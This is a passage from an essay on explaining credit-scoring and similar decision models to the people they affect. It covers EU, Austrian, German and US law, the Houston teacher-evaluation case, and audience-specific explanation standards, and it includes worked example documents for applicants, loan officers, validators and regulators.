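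CK got less power to check the answer than the expert had recommended. If D&B believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. In its ruling, the court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on European consumer law, welcomes the ruling as a first step but notes that people still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. D&B must, however, explain any real difference between the score it sent CK and the one behind the refusal.

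### What happened next in Austria and Germany

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the Vienna court had to decide what D&B must send CK. Other authorities soon applied the ruling to other people's scores. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the method would probably not be enough, that the answer must address the individual's own case, and that companies could face fines.

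PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a similar case, which Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided in May 2025 on a complaint from 2018. The agency had denied making automated decisions, and it emerged only in court that it had sent other companies scores for the complainant that meant "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret, but it didn't specify what was secret or give the court the material to assess. The court ordered it to explain the score within four weeks.

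Some authorities have asked for more than a counterfactual. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a judgment by a German regional court, requires an agency to explain which input data affect a score, how they affect it and with what weight. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 after an energy supplier had automatically rejected a customer. The authority required an account of the data, the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and the importance of each input. This is close to the expert's list in CK's case, except that the expert also included the formula.

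These demands help people only if "input" means something they recognise. An agency that gave the exact weight of q would disclose the weight of an input but fail the CJEU's test of intelligibility. The safest course for an agency is probably to convert the weights back to familiar features where it can, and otherwise to describe the transformation in words.

Many people never get to argue about the content of an explanation because they must first show that they are entitled to one. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company's system could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. He asked the credit agency for an explanation in 2021, and a lower court agreed that he should have one. The higher court overturned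 that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had never established that anyone had made an automated decision about him, and it was not enough that the score could have led to one.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has taken a similar position. Bergmann's *SCHUFA-Score: BGH stärkt das Auskunftsrecht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA's duty to explain a score in more detail depends on whether a company based its decision substantially on that score. A customer will often find this hard to prove because she doesn't know how the company made its decision.

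### Germany's scoring law

Germany has since written more specific rules into section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. The section took effect on 20 November 2026 and covers scores that predict a person's behaviour for decisions about contracts, as well as credit agencies' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. Its wording and the reasons for it are in a report by the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

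Anyone who asks must receive, in clear and simple language:

- the personal data and criteria behind the score
- the relative weights of the criteria, and categories of criteria, that influence it most
- how informative that particular score is
- the scores themselves and who received them

The company must keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. The duty to inform applies to anyone who produces such scores and, as written, doesn't depend on a refusal. Someone in the Austrian mail-order customer's position therefore seems to have a better chance in Germany.

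The section doesn't define "criteria". During work on an earlier version of the law, consumer advocates asked for a definition so that people could connect what they were told with something they had done. Without a definition, a lender might argue that q is a criterion, although the lender would struggle to describe q in clear and simple language.

The committee's advice on how to convey that a score is informative shows how hard it is to write for ordinary readers. It suggests stating a Gini coefficient as an understandable measure. In credit scoring, this is a rescaled version of the AUC:

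Gini = (2 × AUC) − 1

The hand-made scorecard in the loan example had an AUC of 0.850, so its Gini coefficient was 0.70. An applicant who doesn't know what an AUC is will learn little from this. The number is also the same for everyone the model scores, so it doesn't measure how reliable her own score is. The committee's other suggestion, to compare her score with those of other parts of the population, is more likely to help.

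Besides requiring disclosure, the law bars scores from using a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health data. All three examples on the expert's list in CK's case (date of birth, address and sex) would be barred. So would the postcode feature, however well a lender explained it. It is less clear whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, which can earn up to 94 points in SCHUFA's new score.

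A ban protects people who would never read an explanation, but it can lower accuracy and may be possible to get around. The right-wing AfD party objected in committee that borrowers would consent to the use of the forbidden data to get better terms. The objection has some force, because section 37a leaves the GDPR's exception for consent in place. Austria has been more permissive than Germany. heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (September 2026) reported a ruling by Austria's Supreme Court that agencies may score people's creditworthiness without any real information about how they pay their bills.

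The committee expects few people to use their new rights. It estimates that about 20,000 people a year will challenge a decision based on a score, and allows companies 15 minutes of staff time for each challenge, at a total cost of €170,000. Fifteen minutes may be enough to correct a wrong balance, but hardly enough to consider whether a criterion is fair.

The same legislation gives borrowers a smaller right at an earlier stage. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), lenders must tell borrowers clearly when automated processing of their data has shaped the terms of a loan offer, but they don't have to say which data mattered.

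### Proposed changes to the GDPR, and the AI Act

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. One would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts read it, a lender might use this to deny an explanation to someone who wants to contest a loan refusal. Another amendment would make it easier to justify automated decisions about contracts. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, wrote in its *DSB Newsletter* (2025) that the proposal went well beyond the technical adjustments usual in an omnibus, and that it expected at least two to three years of negotiations.

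The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and for the people affected by their decisions. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that deployers can understand. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when a deployer uses such a system to make a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

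This division makes sense for engineered features. A bank's risk department may need to know that a model uses the logarithm of income, while a customer needs to know that her income counted against her. Article 86 may also help people whom the GDPR leaves out, since it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and CDBF thinks the judgment in CK's case could help courts decide how much Article 86 requires. However, the act covers only AI systems, and it is debatable whether a simple scorecard is one.

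The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

The United States has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so an American applicant doesn't face the question that held up the Austrian mail-order customer for five years.

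The reasons she receives may be brief, however. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to be helpful, according to the commentary. A European counterfactual would be more useful if she wants to know what to change, but the American list better shows what the lender held against her.

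One way the commentary describes to pick the reasons from a scoring system is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, and name the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose the average applicant gets 12 points for card use and 1 for income on the hand-made scorecard. The loan applicant got 0 and −3, so card use is the first reason, at 12 points short, and income is the second, at 4 points short.

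The same method fails if the lender applies it directly to engineered features. In the principal-components version of the loan model, the principal reason would be q, which isn't specific in a way that helps her. The lender has to convert the weights back to the original features first, which gives the same two reasons as before. If the model also contained the product of card use and income, the lender would have to choose a rule for dividing its effect between them. With two factors, the choice of rule might only change their order, but with hundreds of features it could determine which four reasons appear in the letter.

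A lender can also assign a plain-language reason to each engineered feature in advance. The average card use over a year, its logarithm and its recent trend could all share the reason "proportion of credit limit in use". This works well as long as the phrase describes what the model measured, but a vague enough phrase could be assigned to almost any feature.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees this area, stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, even if they don't understand their own models. The CJEU reached much the same conclusion about complexity three years later. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on its sample form. For example, if a model rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be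 an adequate reason. The circulars are only the bureau's reading of the law, and its leadership can withdraw them, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the act and Regulation B.

American law does not require a lender's reasons for denying credit to make sense to the applicant. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. Selbst and Barocas would call such a reason nonintuitive. The applicant can check how old her car is, but the regulation gives her no right to be told why its age matters.

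## Is disclosure worth anything to people who cannot read it?

If a lender published its entire model, including the weights on the principal components p and q, almost no applicant could read it. Publication might still help applicants if someone else read the model for them. It might also do nothing for them, or leave them worse off by making the lender look more open than it is.

### Seeing a model without knowing it

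The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people need "intelligent openness", not just disclosure. *Trustworthy Algorithms*, a 2018 talk by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, lists her four requirements: information should be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics* reproduces definitions of these terms for scientific data from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Data are accessible if people can readily find them in a form they can use, intelligible if those who want to scrutinise them can understand them, and assessable if people can judge how reliable they are.

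The lender's list of weights would be accessible, but for most applicants it would fail the other three requirements. An applicant doesn't know what q is, can't change q on its own, and can't judge whether the weights predict defaults well. A statistician could understand the formula and use it to recalculate a score, but she couldn't assess it without records of who had repaid. SCHUFA's table of points does much better, because ordinary customers can find it, follow it and add up their own totals, but they can't use it to assess how well the score predicts defaults.

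*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea, 2023) summarises their argument that even developers don't always understand their own systems, which also change over time. Understanding a system also doesn't automatically give people power over it. The woman who lost 94 SCHUFA points by moving house knows exactly which rule lowered her score, but she still has no say over it.

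Disclosure may even discourage scrutiny. The British government let anyone examine the details of the 2050 Calculator, its model of energy use and emissions. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) report that the developers said very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that the model's openness made people less inclined to contest its results. This is only the developers' impression, and someone refused a loan has a stronger reason to look than someone reading about national emissions. But a lender could benefit in the same way from publishing weights that nobody reads.

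O'Neill also worried, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that people may be less honest when they know their words will become public. For example, a head teacher might write a bland reference instead of a frank one. Nguyen quotes her in *Transparency is Surveillance* and builds on this to argue that experts may hide their real reasons and invent others for the public.

A published formula is harder to falsify than a letter of reference, because anyone who knows her own data and score can check whether the formula produces that score. Public pressure would instead affect the earlier choice of which features to include. A hospital that had to defend every feature in public might replace the trend in a patient's lactate level with a less accurate measure that sounded more familiar.

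### Reading on behalf of others

Many people have pensions invested in companies whose accounts they have never read and couldn't follow. They still benefit when those accounts are published, because auditors, analysts, journalists and rival companies read them. Managers who expect such readers also have a reason not to cheat. A published scoring model could protect borrowers in the same way. An expert might notice that a feature stands in for race, and a newspaper might report it. A lender that expected to be caught might leave the feature out.

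For disclosure to help people who can't read the model, an expert has to read it for them, and she needs more than the weights. If she learns the weight on hashed column 212, she still can't tell which employers share that column without the formula that assigns them to it. To test the model's accuracy, she needs data on past borrowers. She also needs a reason to do work that could take weeks, and a way to report her findings that the lender can't ignore, such as through a court, a regulator or the press.

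The 2050 Calculator gave outsiders access, but few had enough of a motive to use it. Bates and colleagues recall that in 2011 the British government expected published data to create an army of "armchair auditors". When the researchers tried to write clear accounts of data systems at three British public bodies, they struggled because the organisations knew far more than they did, they were uncertain about the systems, and they lacked resources. Amateurs working in their spare time would presumably find it harder.

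Few people can also read a model competently, and those who can may share its developers' assumptions. Kemper and Kolkman give the example of Pensim2, a British government model that simulates individual people over time. One of its reviewers, the US Congressional Budget Office, uses the same general type of model, so its reviewers understood the method well but were unlikely to question whether it was the right one. A developer who worked on Pensim2 could describe how it applied its parameters but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. An outsider could read all of the code and still not know this.

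Accountants have several advantages over people who audit models. They work to common standards, so they don't have to relearn what "revenue" means at each company, whereas each lender can define its own q. The law often requires companies to pay for an audit and open their books. Borrowers could have similar help. Bates and colleagues describe Obar's proposal for intermediaries, comparable to trustees, lawyers and accountants, who would interpret complex information about data systems for people and protect their interests.

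In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk is suspicious of such intermediaries. She argues that technical disclosure gives power mainly to AI experts from private companies, who can evaluate a model or obscure its details without answering to the public. She instead wants governments to justify the whole system in terms the public understands, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, and to let people judge it by standards they have set politically.

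Her objection applies more to some intermediaries than to others. A consultant hired by a lender answers to the lender, but a union or consumer organisation answers to its members or supporters. Pamuk's alternative also needs expert readers at some point. If a government gave a clear and attractive account of how its system treats poor families, somebody would still have to check it against the data.

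SCHUFA's new score offers some support for the idea that people can rely on others to read a disclosure for them. The consumer federation vzbv recorded complaints about the score's penalty for changing contracts, and SCHUFA says it is working on this. But the criteria were readable, and many of the objections came from ordinary customers. The case for publishing a model that only experts can read still depends heavily on the comparison with company accounts.

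### The Houston teachers

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) is a well-known American case about a score that people could not check. The model was secret, though the case is easy to misread as one about a disclosed model that was too complicated.

From 2011 to 2015, the district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system belonging to the software company SAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. The system then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

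Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

A teacher with an index of at least 2 was "well above" expectations, and one below −2 was "well below". A teacher with an EVAAS score of −1.5 and a standard error of 0.76 would have an index of −1.97, but with a standard error of 0.74 her index would be −2.03 and she would fall into the lowest category. The index is also an engineered feature that is easy to misunderstand. If her standard error were 0.5, for instance because she had taught more pupils, the same score would give an index of −3. She might think she had done much worse, when the district was only more certain of the same result.

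Pupils' test results made up half of a teacher's appraisal for most of this period. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective, and it made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract.

The opinion gives a fairly precise account of what teachers could see:

| | What teachers received | What they did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A general description and a guide to reading the report | The equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions |
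| Their own pupils | A list of names, with the share of each pupil's teaching credited to them | The pupils' full test records |
| Comparison group | An explanation that the score measures growth against other pupils | The test scores of those other pupils across the state |

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which neither calculated nor audited the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, saw far more of the code than any teacher, but he couldn't reproduce the scores either. He still lacked some of SAS's information, so his failure doesn't show that an expert with full access would have failed.

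Publishing the code would not have been enough for a teacher to check her score. The district explained that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change every other teacher's report. The court inferred that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others. Some of that data would be the test results of other teachers' students, which a school district could hardly publish, so a confidential check by an expert would be more practical.

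The experts could examine how the scores behaved without seeing the whole calculation. The teachers argued that the scores fluctuated a lot, depended on which test the district used, and were biased by the type and size of a teacher's classes. Experts disagreed about how much such problems mattered. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, lists Rothstein and Amrein-Beardsley as witnesses for the teachers, and the researchers Tom Kane and John Friedman for the district. Even Rothstein agreed there was fairly good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

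The court decided in May 2017 that one of the teachers' claims could go to trial. The US Constitution entitles public employees with a protected interest in their jobs to a fair procedure before they lose them, and the court found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. It relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for using drugs. The controllers won because their urine samples no longer existed, so they couldn't have them retested. They presumably would have hired a laboratory, so the right to a retest was valuable to them even if they knew no chemistry. Similarly, a teacher could benefit from access to equations that only her union's expert could read.

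The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It wrote that if secret algorithms are incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. It also did not require the model to be understandable or good. It counted a score as accurate as long as SAS had used the right data and followed its own method correctly. The district won on the other claims, including that the scores were irrational and that the system was too vague. The court rejected the vagueness claim because teachers had general information about how the system worked and knew they could lose their jobs over a low score.

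The claim about procedure never reached trial. Loewus (2017) reported in October that the two sides had settled, in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

The teachers therefore had someone competent to read the model, a strong motive and a court to report to, but they lacked access. The case shows how much outsiders can achieve by challenging secrecy, but not how much they would have learned from full disclosure, because nobody disclosed the model in full.

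### Reasons without the whole model

Companies often want to keep their models secret for commercial reasons. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to do this while giving each refused applicant a true reason. Its main concern is that rivals could send a lender many invented applications, record the answers and train a copy of the model. Explanations make copying easier because each one can reveal how the model treats a whole group of people.

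Their method is for models that consist of rules, and it adds conditions to the rule that led to the refusal. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, and the applicant is 19. The lender tells her only that it refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that older people with the same income would be refused too. If 1,000 past applicants had incomes that low and only 60 of them were 20 or younger, the explanation reveals the outcome for 60 people instead of 1,000. A program searches for the conditions that reveal the least, within a limit on how many the lender may add.

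Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data with simulated attackers who could each submit 2,000 applications. On two of the datasets, the added conditions usually made the model harder to copy than giving the bare rule did, and sometimes almost as hard as giving no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the third. The explanations were also true of everyone they described, whereas explanations from LIME, a popular method that approximates a model around a single case, wrongly covered about 20% of the approved applicants in one dataset.

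However, an explanation can be true and still give bad advice. The 19-year-old would naturally conclude that she should apply again when she turns 21, but she would be refused again because her age had nothing to do with the decision. Zhong and colleagues would have the lender warn her that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that warning wouldn't tell her that one of the stated conditions was irrelevant. They hope that applicants will use the explanations to check their data, appeal or improve their chances, but their experiments involved no applicants. The method also assumes that applicants can understand the conditions. An explanation such as "Your q is above 1.2" would be just as faithful but useless to her.

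The method also hinders watchdogs, because a journalist who collects refusal letters to work out how a lender treats young people is doing much the same thing as a rival who wants to copy the model. If individuals get only partial reasons, a regulator or independent auditor needs confidential access to the whole model.

Pamuk has a more basic objection to giving people only enough information to change their own outcome. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as getting mental health treatment or moving to a new home. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and couldn't question whether the advice made sense. The advice would give them a way to keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

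### Testing a model instead of reading it

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that people should be asking for interpretability. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or ensuring that decisions are justified. There may be better ways to achieve those goals. An auditor can check whether a lender treats women worse than men with the same repayment record by comparing its decisions about the two groups, without reading the model's weights. The teachers' complaints about fluctuating scores were also about results.

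The charge of vagueness is weaker when a claim about intelligibility names an audience and a task, because researchers can then test it, as they did with apartment prices and family trees. The point about goals is harder to answer, because participants in those experiments did not learn from reading a model whether it was fair, and seeing the weights made some people worse at spotting a mistaken apartment price.

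*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses London's argument that we should judge algorithms by how well they perform in tests, because doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman replies that the doctors could still explain why they had chosen aspirin, for instance because it had helped similar patients. A model that makes or supports a decision is more comparable to the doctor than to the aspirin.

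Robbins argues that explanations are useful only if somebody already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that developers could then write those considerations into a simple program instead of using machine learning. But Buijsman observes that people can often recognise a good decision without being able to write rules for making one. A passenger, for example, can tell whether somebody drives well. The screener who thought that missing dates of birth should not protect a child had noticed something worth investigating, though she could not have written a better model.

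Testing also has limits. The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia matched the hospitals' records, so further records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed it. The researchers read the rule and recognised that acting on it would be dangerous. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it hinders making sure a model works in new settings or helping clinicians make good decisions with it. The asthma rule would have failed on both counts. The case for reading a model is weaker when hospitals have tested it in the setting where they use it and doctors can recognise its errors.

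Tests of a whole system also can't settle an individual case. Even if EVAAS had been right about 99% of teachers, that would not have helped a teacher whose score included somebody else's pupils. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, rather than see the algorithm's inner workings, in order to trust or contest it. Most teachers probably wanted that kind of explanation. But if the district had told a teacher that her rating was correct because her pupils had made too little progress, she would still have needed someone with access to the data and the equations to check whether this was true.

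## How can an audience's needs be turned into a transparency requirement?

The Houston teachers wanted to know whether their own scores were correct. Their union's expert needed the equations and other pupils' test results to check them, while the court only had to know whether anybody could check the calculation. If the district had required only that SAS be "transparent", SAS could have decided which of these needs to meet. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several ways to make such a requirement more specific.

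### Roles, knowledge and questions

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people by their role in relation to a model. Creators build it, operators enter data and read the output, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects, data-subjects are the people whose records the creators used for training, and examiners audit the system. At a bank, the employee who deals with the customer is an operator, and senior staff are the executors because they set the rules that turn a score into a decision.

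Tomsett and colleagues' list of audiences includes past borrowers, who may want to know what the lender did with their data. Zytek and colleagues' list does not. Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish the employee who announces a refusal from the manager who could change the rule. They note that people in different roles can have conflicting goals. For example, an applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may worry that she will game the model. They call their scheme a first draft, and they disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a model recommends a treatment.

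Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that schemes like this mix up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both use a model's output to decide on a treatment, but they need very different explanations. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A borrower who has never heard of logistic regression might know, unlike the developer, that card balances in her town rose because a factory closed.

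Anyone might need to find errors in a model, contest a decision or learn how a company uses their data. Suresh and colleagues classified 58 papers on interpretability and found that 21 discussed debugging or improving a model, but only seven discussed contesting a decision and six discussed understanding how one's data is used. These last two were the least common of the seven objectives they listed, although they are probably the most important to a rejected applicant.

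Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the questions people ask about a model and sorts them with a scheme David Marr used to explain vision and other abilities of the brain. A what-question is about which output the model gives for which input. A why-question is about the facts in the world that make the output appropriate. How-questions are about the steps between input and output, and where-questions are about the hardware. Zednik thinks that operators mostly ask what, creators ask how and where, and everyone else asks why.

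When a model uses engineered features, a why-question calls for an answer about the world instead of the model's variables. A loan applicant who is told "You use half of your credit limit" learns something about herself that she can check and change, whereas "Your q is 1.273" describes an input to the model.

But the questions don't divide so neatly between roles. Zednik imagines a credit model that has learned to combine data into something like character traits and treats an applicant as "foolhardy" because of a past loss in a Ponzi scheme. Zednik discusses this as part of how the model works, which is mainly the creators' concern, but surely the applicant would want to know it too. Zednik also read the GDPR as covering only why-questions, but the EU's highest court has since required companies to explain the procedure they actually applied.

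### Two attempts at a standard

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes four requirements for an explainable system. The system should give reasons for its output, the intended audience should understand these reasons, the reasons should be accurate, and the system should work only under the conditions its developers designed it for.

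The second principle, "meaningful", requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. Accuracy has to be a separate principle because an applicant could understand a letter that gave the wrong reason. The two principles can also conflict, since a complete account may be too detailed for most people to use. The last principle also matters for engineered features. For an applicant with no credit card, card use is 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the lender should send her case to a person instead of quietly filling in the median.

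NIST's principles don't include a pass mark, and Phillips and colleagues describe measuring understanding as ongoing work. They list methods researchers have used, such as asking people to predict the model's output for a new case or its response to a change in the input. They also cite a review of forensic evidence, which found that most types of explanation forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand. This is a good reason not to rely on an expert's belief that she has been clear.

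The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, wanted requirements that an assessor could check objectively. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft with a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For the users of a robot, the levels are:

| Level | What the maker must provide |
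|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" |

The draft left level 5 undefined for this group. The IEEE published the final version in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022).

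The draft covers loan recommendation systems as well as robots, but it would not guarantee much to a loan applicant. She has no obvious place among the five groups, because the user of a credit model is the loan officer. The assessor also checks only whether each item is present, so a function that gave the explanation "because your q was 1.273" might still reach level 3, even though the draft defines transparency as information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder".

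The more useful idea for lenders is that a company should write down, before it designs a product, which level of transparency each group needs and why that group doesn't need a higher one. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals, which decides that users don't need level 3 or 4 because the robot does only a few things and signals them with lights and sounds.

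### What people say they need

These proposals all assume that different groups need different information. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, tested this by surveying 400 people in 27 countries about generative AI tools such as chatbots between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 users, 94 people who build AI products, and 56 who work on AI policy. The researchers also held a focus group with some of the users.

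Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as sources, confidence levels, privacy terms and independent audits. They then said whether an AI tool they used provided each one.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said the information was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
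| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The three groups wanted similar information. All of them rated sources and privacy information highly, although users cared more than the others about sources, and policymakers cared more about audits and training data. The groups differed more in what information they thought they were getting. Smith and colleagues think this suggests that builders have more influence over what companies disclose. That may be true, but the survey results could also mean that builders know better where to look. System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limitations, are often public, yet most users had never heard of them.

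People's priorities also changed with the task, and a requirement based only on job titles would miss these changes. Everyone first considered a chatbot's answer to a question about the magnetic North Pole. For that task, 12% of users put a statement of what the system should not be used for among their top three choices. The share rose to 44% when the question was about a headache that had lasted four hours. Builders became more interested in matters such as audits and training data when they had to choose a model for a product. Policymakers, whose second task was again to judge a chatbot's answer, showed no such shift.

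The survey is weaker evidence about credit models, because loan applicants can't ignore a refusal the way chatbot users can ignore a bad answer. It also measured only what people want, not what they would understand. Many respondents might ask for information about training data and then be unable to use it.

### A procedure

A lender could combine these ideas in five steps:

1. Name the audience, and note what its members are likely to know and how much this varies.
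2. Name the task. An applicant might want to correct a mistake, contest a refusal or qualify next time.
3. Find the vocabulary that the audience already uses for the subject.
4. Choose the features and the amount of detail that serve the task, and record the reason for leaving anything out.
5. Test whether members of the audience can do the task with the information, using a pass mark chosen in advance.

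Researchers have tried all of these steps, but mostly in separate projects. Zytek and colleagues carried out the first three with child-welfare screeners, and Rossberg and colleagues chose features partly by how well people said they understood them. Others tested comprehension, often on students or people recruited online. Suresh and colleagues call studies of real users doing realistic tasks the gold standard but found them relatively rare. The pass mark, the requirement that a lender complete all five steps for every audience, and the four documents below are only proposals, and nobody has tested the documents.

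### One credit model, four documents

Suppose the lender uses the version of the loan model with p and q and refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 20%. The applicant from the earlier example has a predicted probability of 29%.

**The applicant** wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what she could change. She knows her balance, her limit and her income. She would receive this letter:

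> We refused your application because we estimate a 29% chance that you would not repay the loan. Our limit is 20%. We based this estimate on your card balance ($1,500), your card limit ($3,000) and your monthly income ($2,000). The main reason is that you are using 50% of your card limit, while our average borrower uses 30%. The second reason is your income. With the same income and card limit, you would have qualified with a balance of $1,080 or less. If any of these figures is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

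To test the letter, the lender could ask recent loan applicants whether paying off $300 would have been enough. The correct answer is no, because the balance would still be $1,200. The lender could also ask them which facts it had used and what the applicant should do if it had the wrong income for her.

**The loan officer** has to explain the refusal and decide whether to refer the case to a senior colleague. *Transparent AI* describes an officer who is used to checking credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order, and recommends fitting explanations into that routine. The officer's screen might read:

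> The estimated risk of default is 29%, and the limit is 20%. Compared with an average borrower, card use of 50% doubles the odds of default, and income of $2,000 raises them by a further half. The customer stated this income, and nobody has verified it. The model has no information about savings, a new job or a partner's income. The case should be referred if any of these could change the decision.

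A suitable test would give officers past cases, some with a wrong income or an important fact missing, and measure whether they referred the right ones. It should include some explanations that sound reasonable but are wrong. *Transparent AI* cites research in which experts tended to trust explanations that matched what they already believed, while laypeople's trust depended on how faithful the explanations were to the model.

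**The model validator** checks the model independently of its developers and knows statistics. She needs the model-ready features, and would receive:

- the formula, log-odds = −2.0 + 0.141p + 0.849q
- the definitions p = (u + v) / √2 and q = (u − v) / √2, where u is (card use − 0.30) / 0.20 and v is (ln income − 8.0) / 0.5
- the rules for missing values and for applicants without a card
- the code, the training data and a separate set of recent loans with their outcomes
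- a worked example, in which this applicant's p of 0.141 and q of 1.273 give log-odds of −0.9
- the template for the applicant's letter and the calculation behind each number in it

The lender could test these documents by planting an error in a copy, such as a wrong standard deviation, and seeing whether a validator finds it.

**The regulator** wants to know whether the lender obeys the law and tells applicants the truth. Her staff know the law and some statistics, but not the lender's abbreviations. They would receive:

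- a description in words of the data, and of every transformation that could affect whether the model is lawful or fair
- refusal and default rates by sex and age group
- a random sample of refusal letters, each with the calculation behind it
- a record of which version of the model was in use on each date
- confidential access to everything the validator received

The record of versions matters because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, an examiner looking into an old decision should get the same explanation the system gave at the time. In a test, the regulator's staff could try to identify a few letters in which the lender had deliberately changed the main reason.

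### Objections

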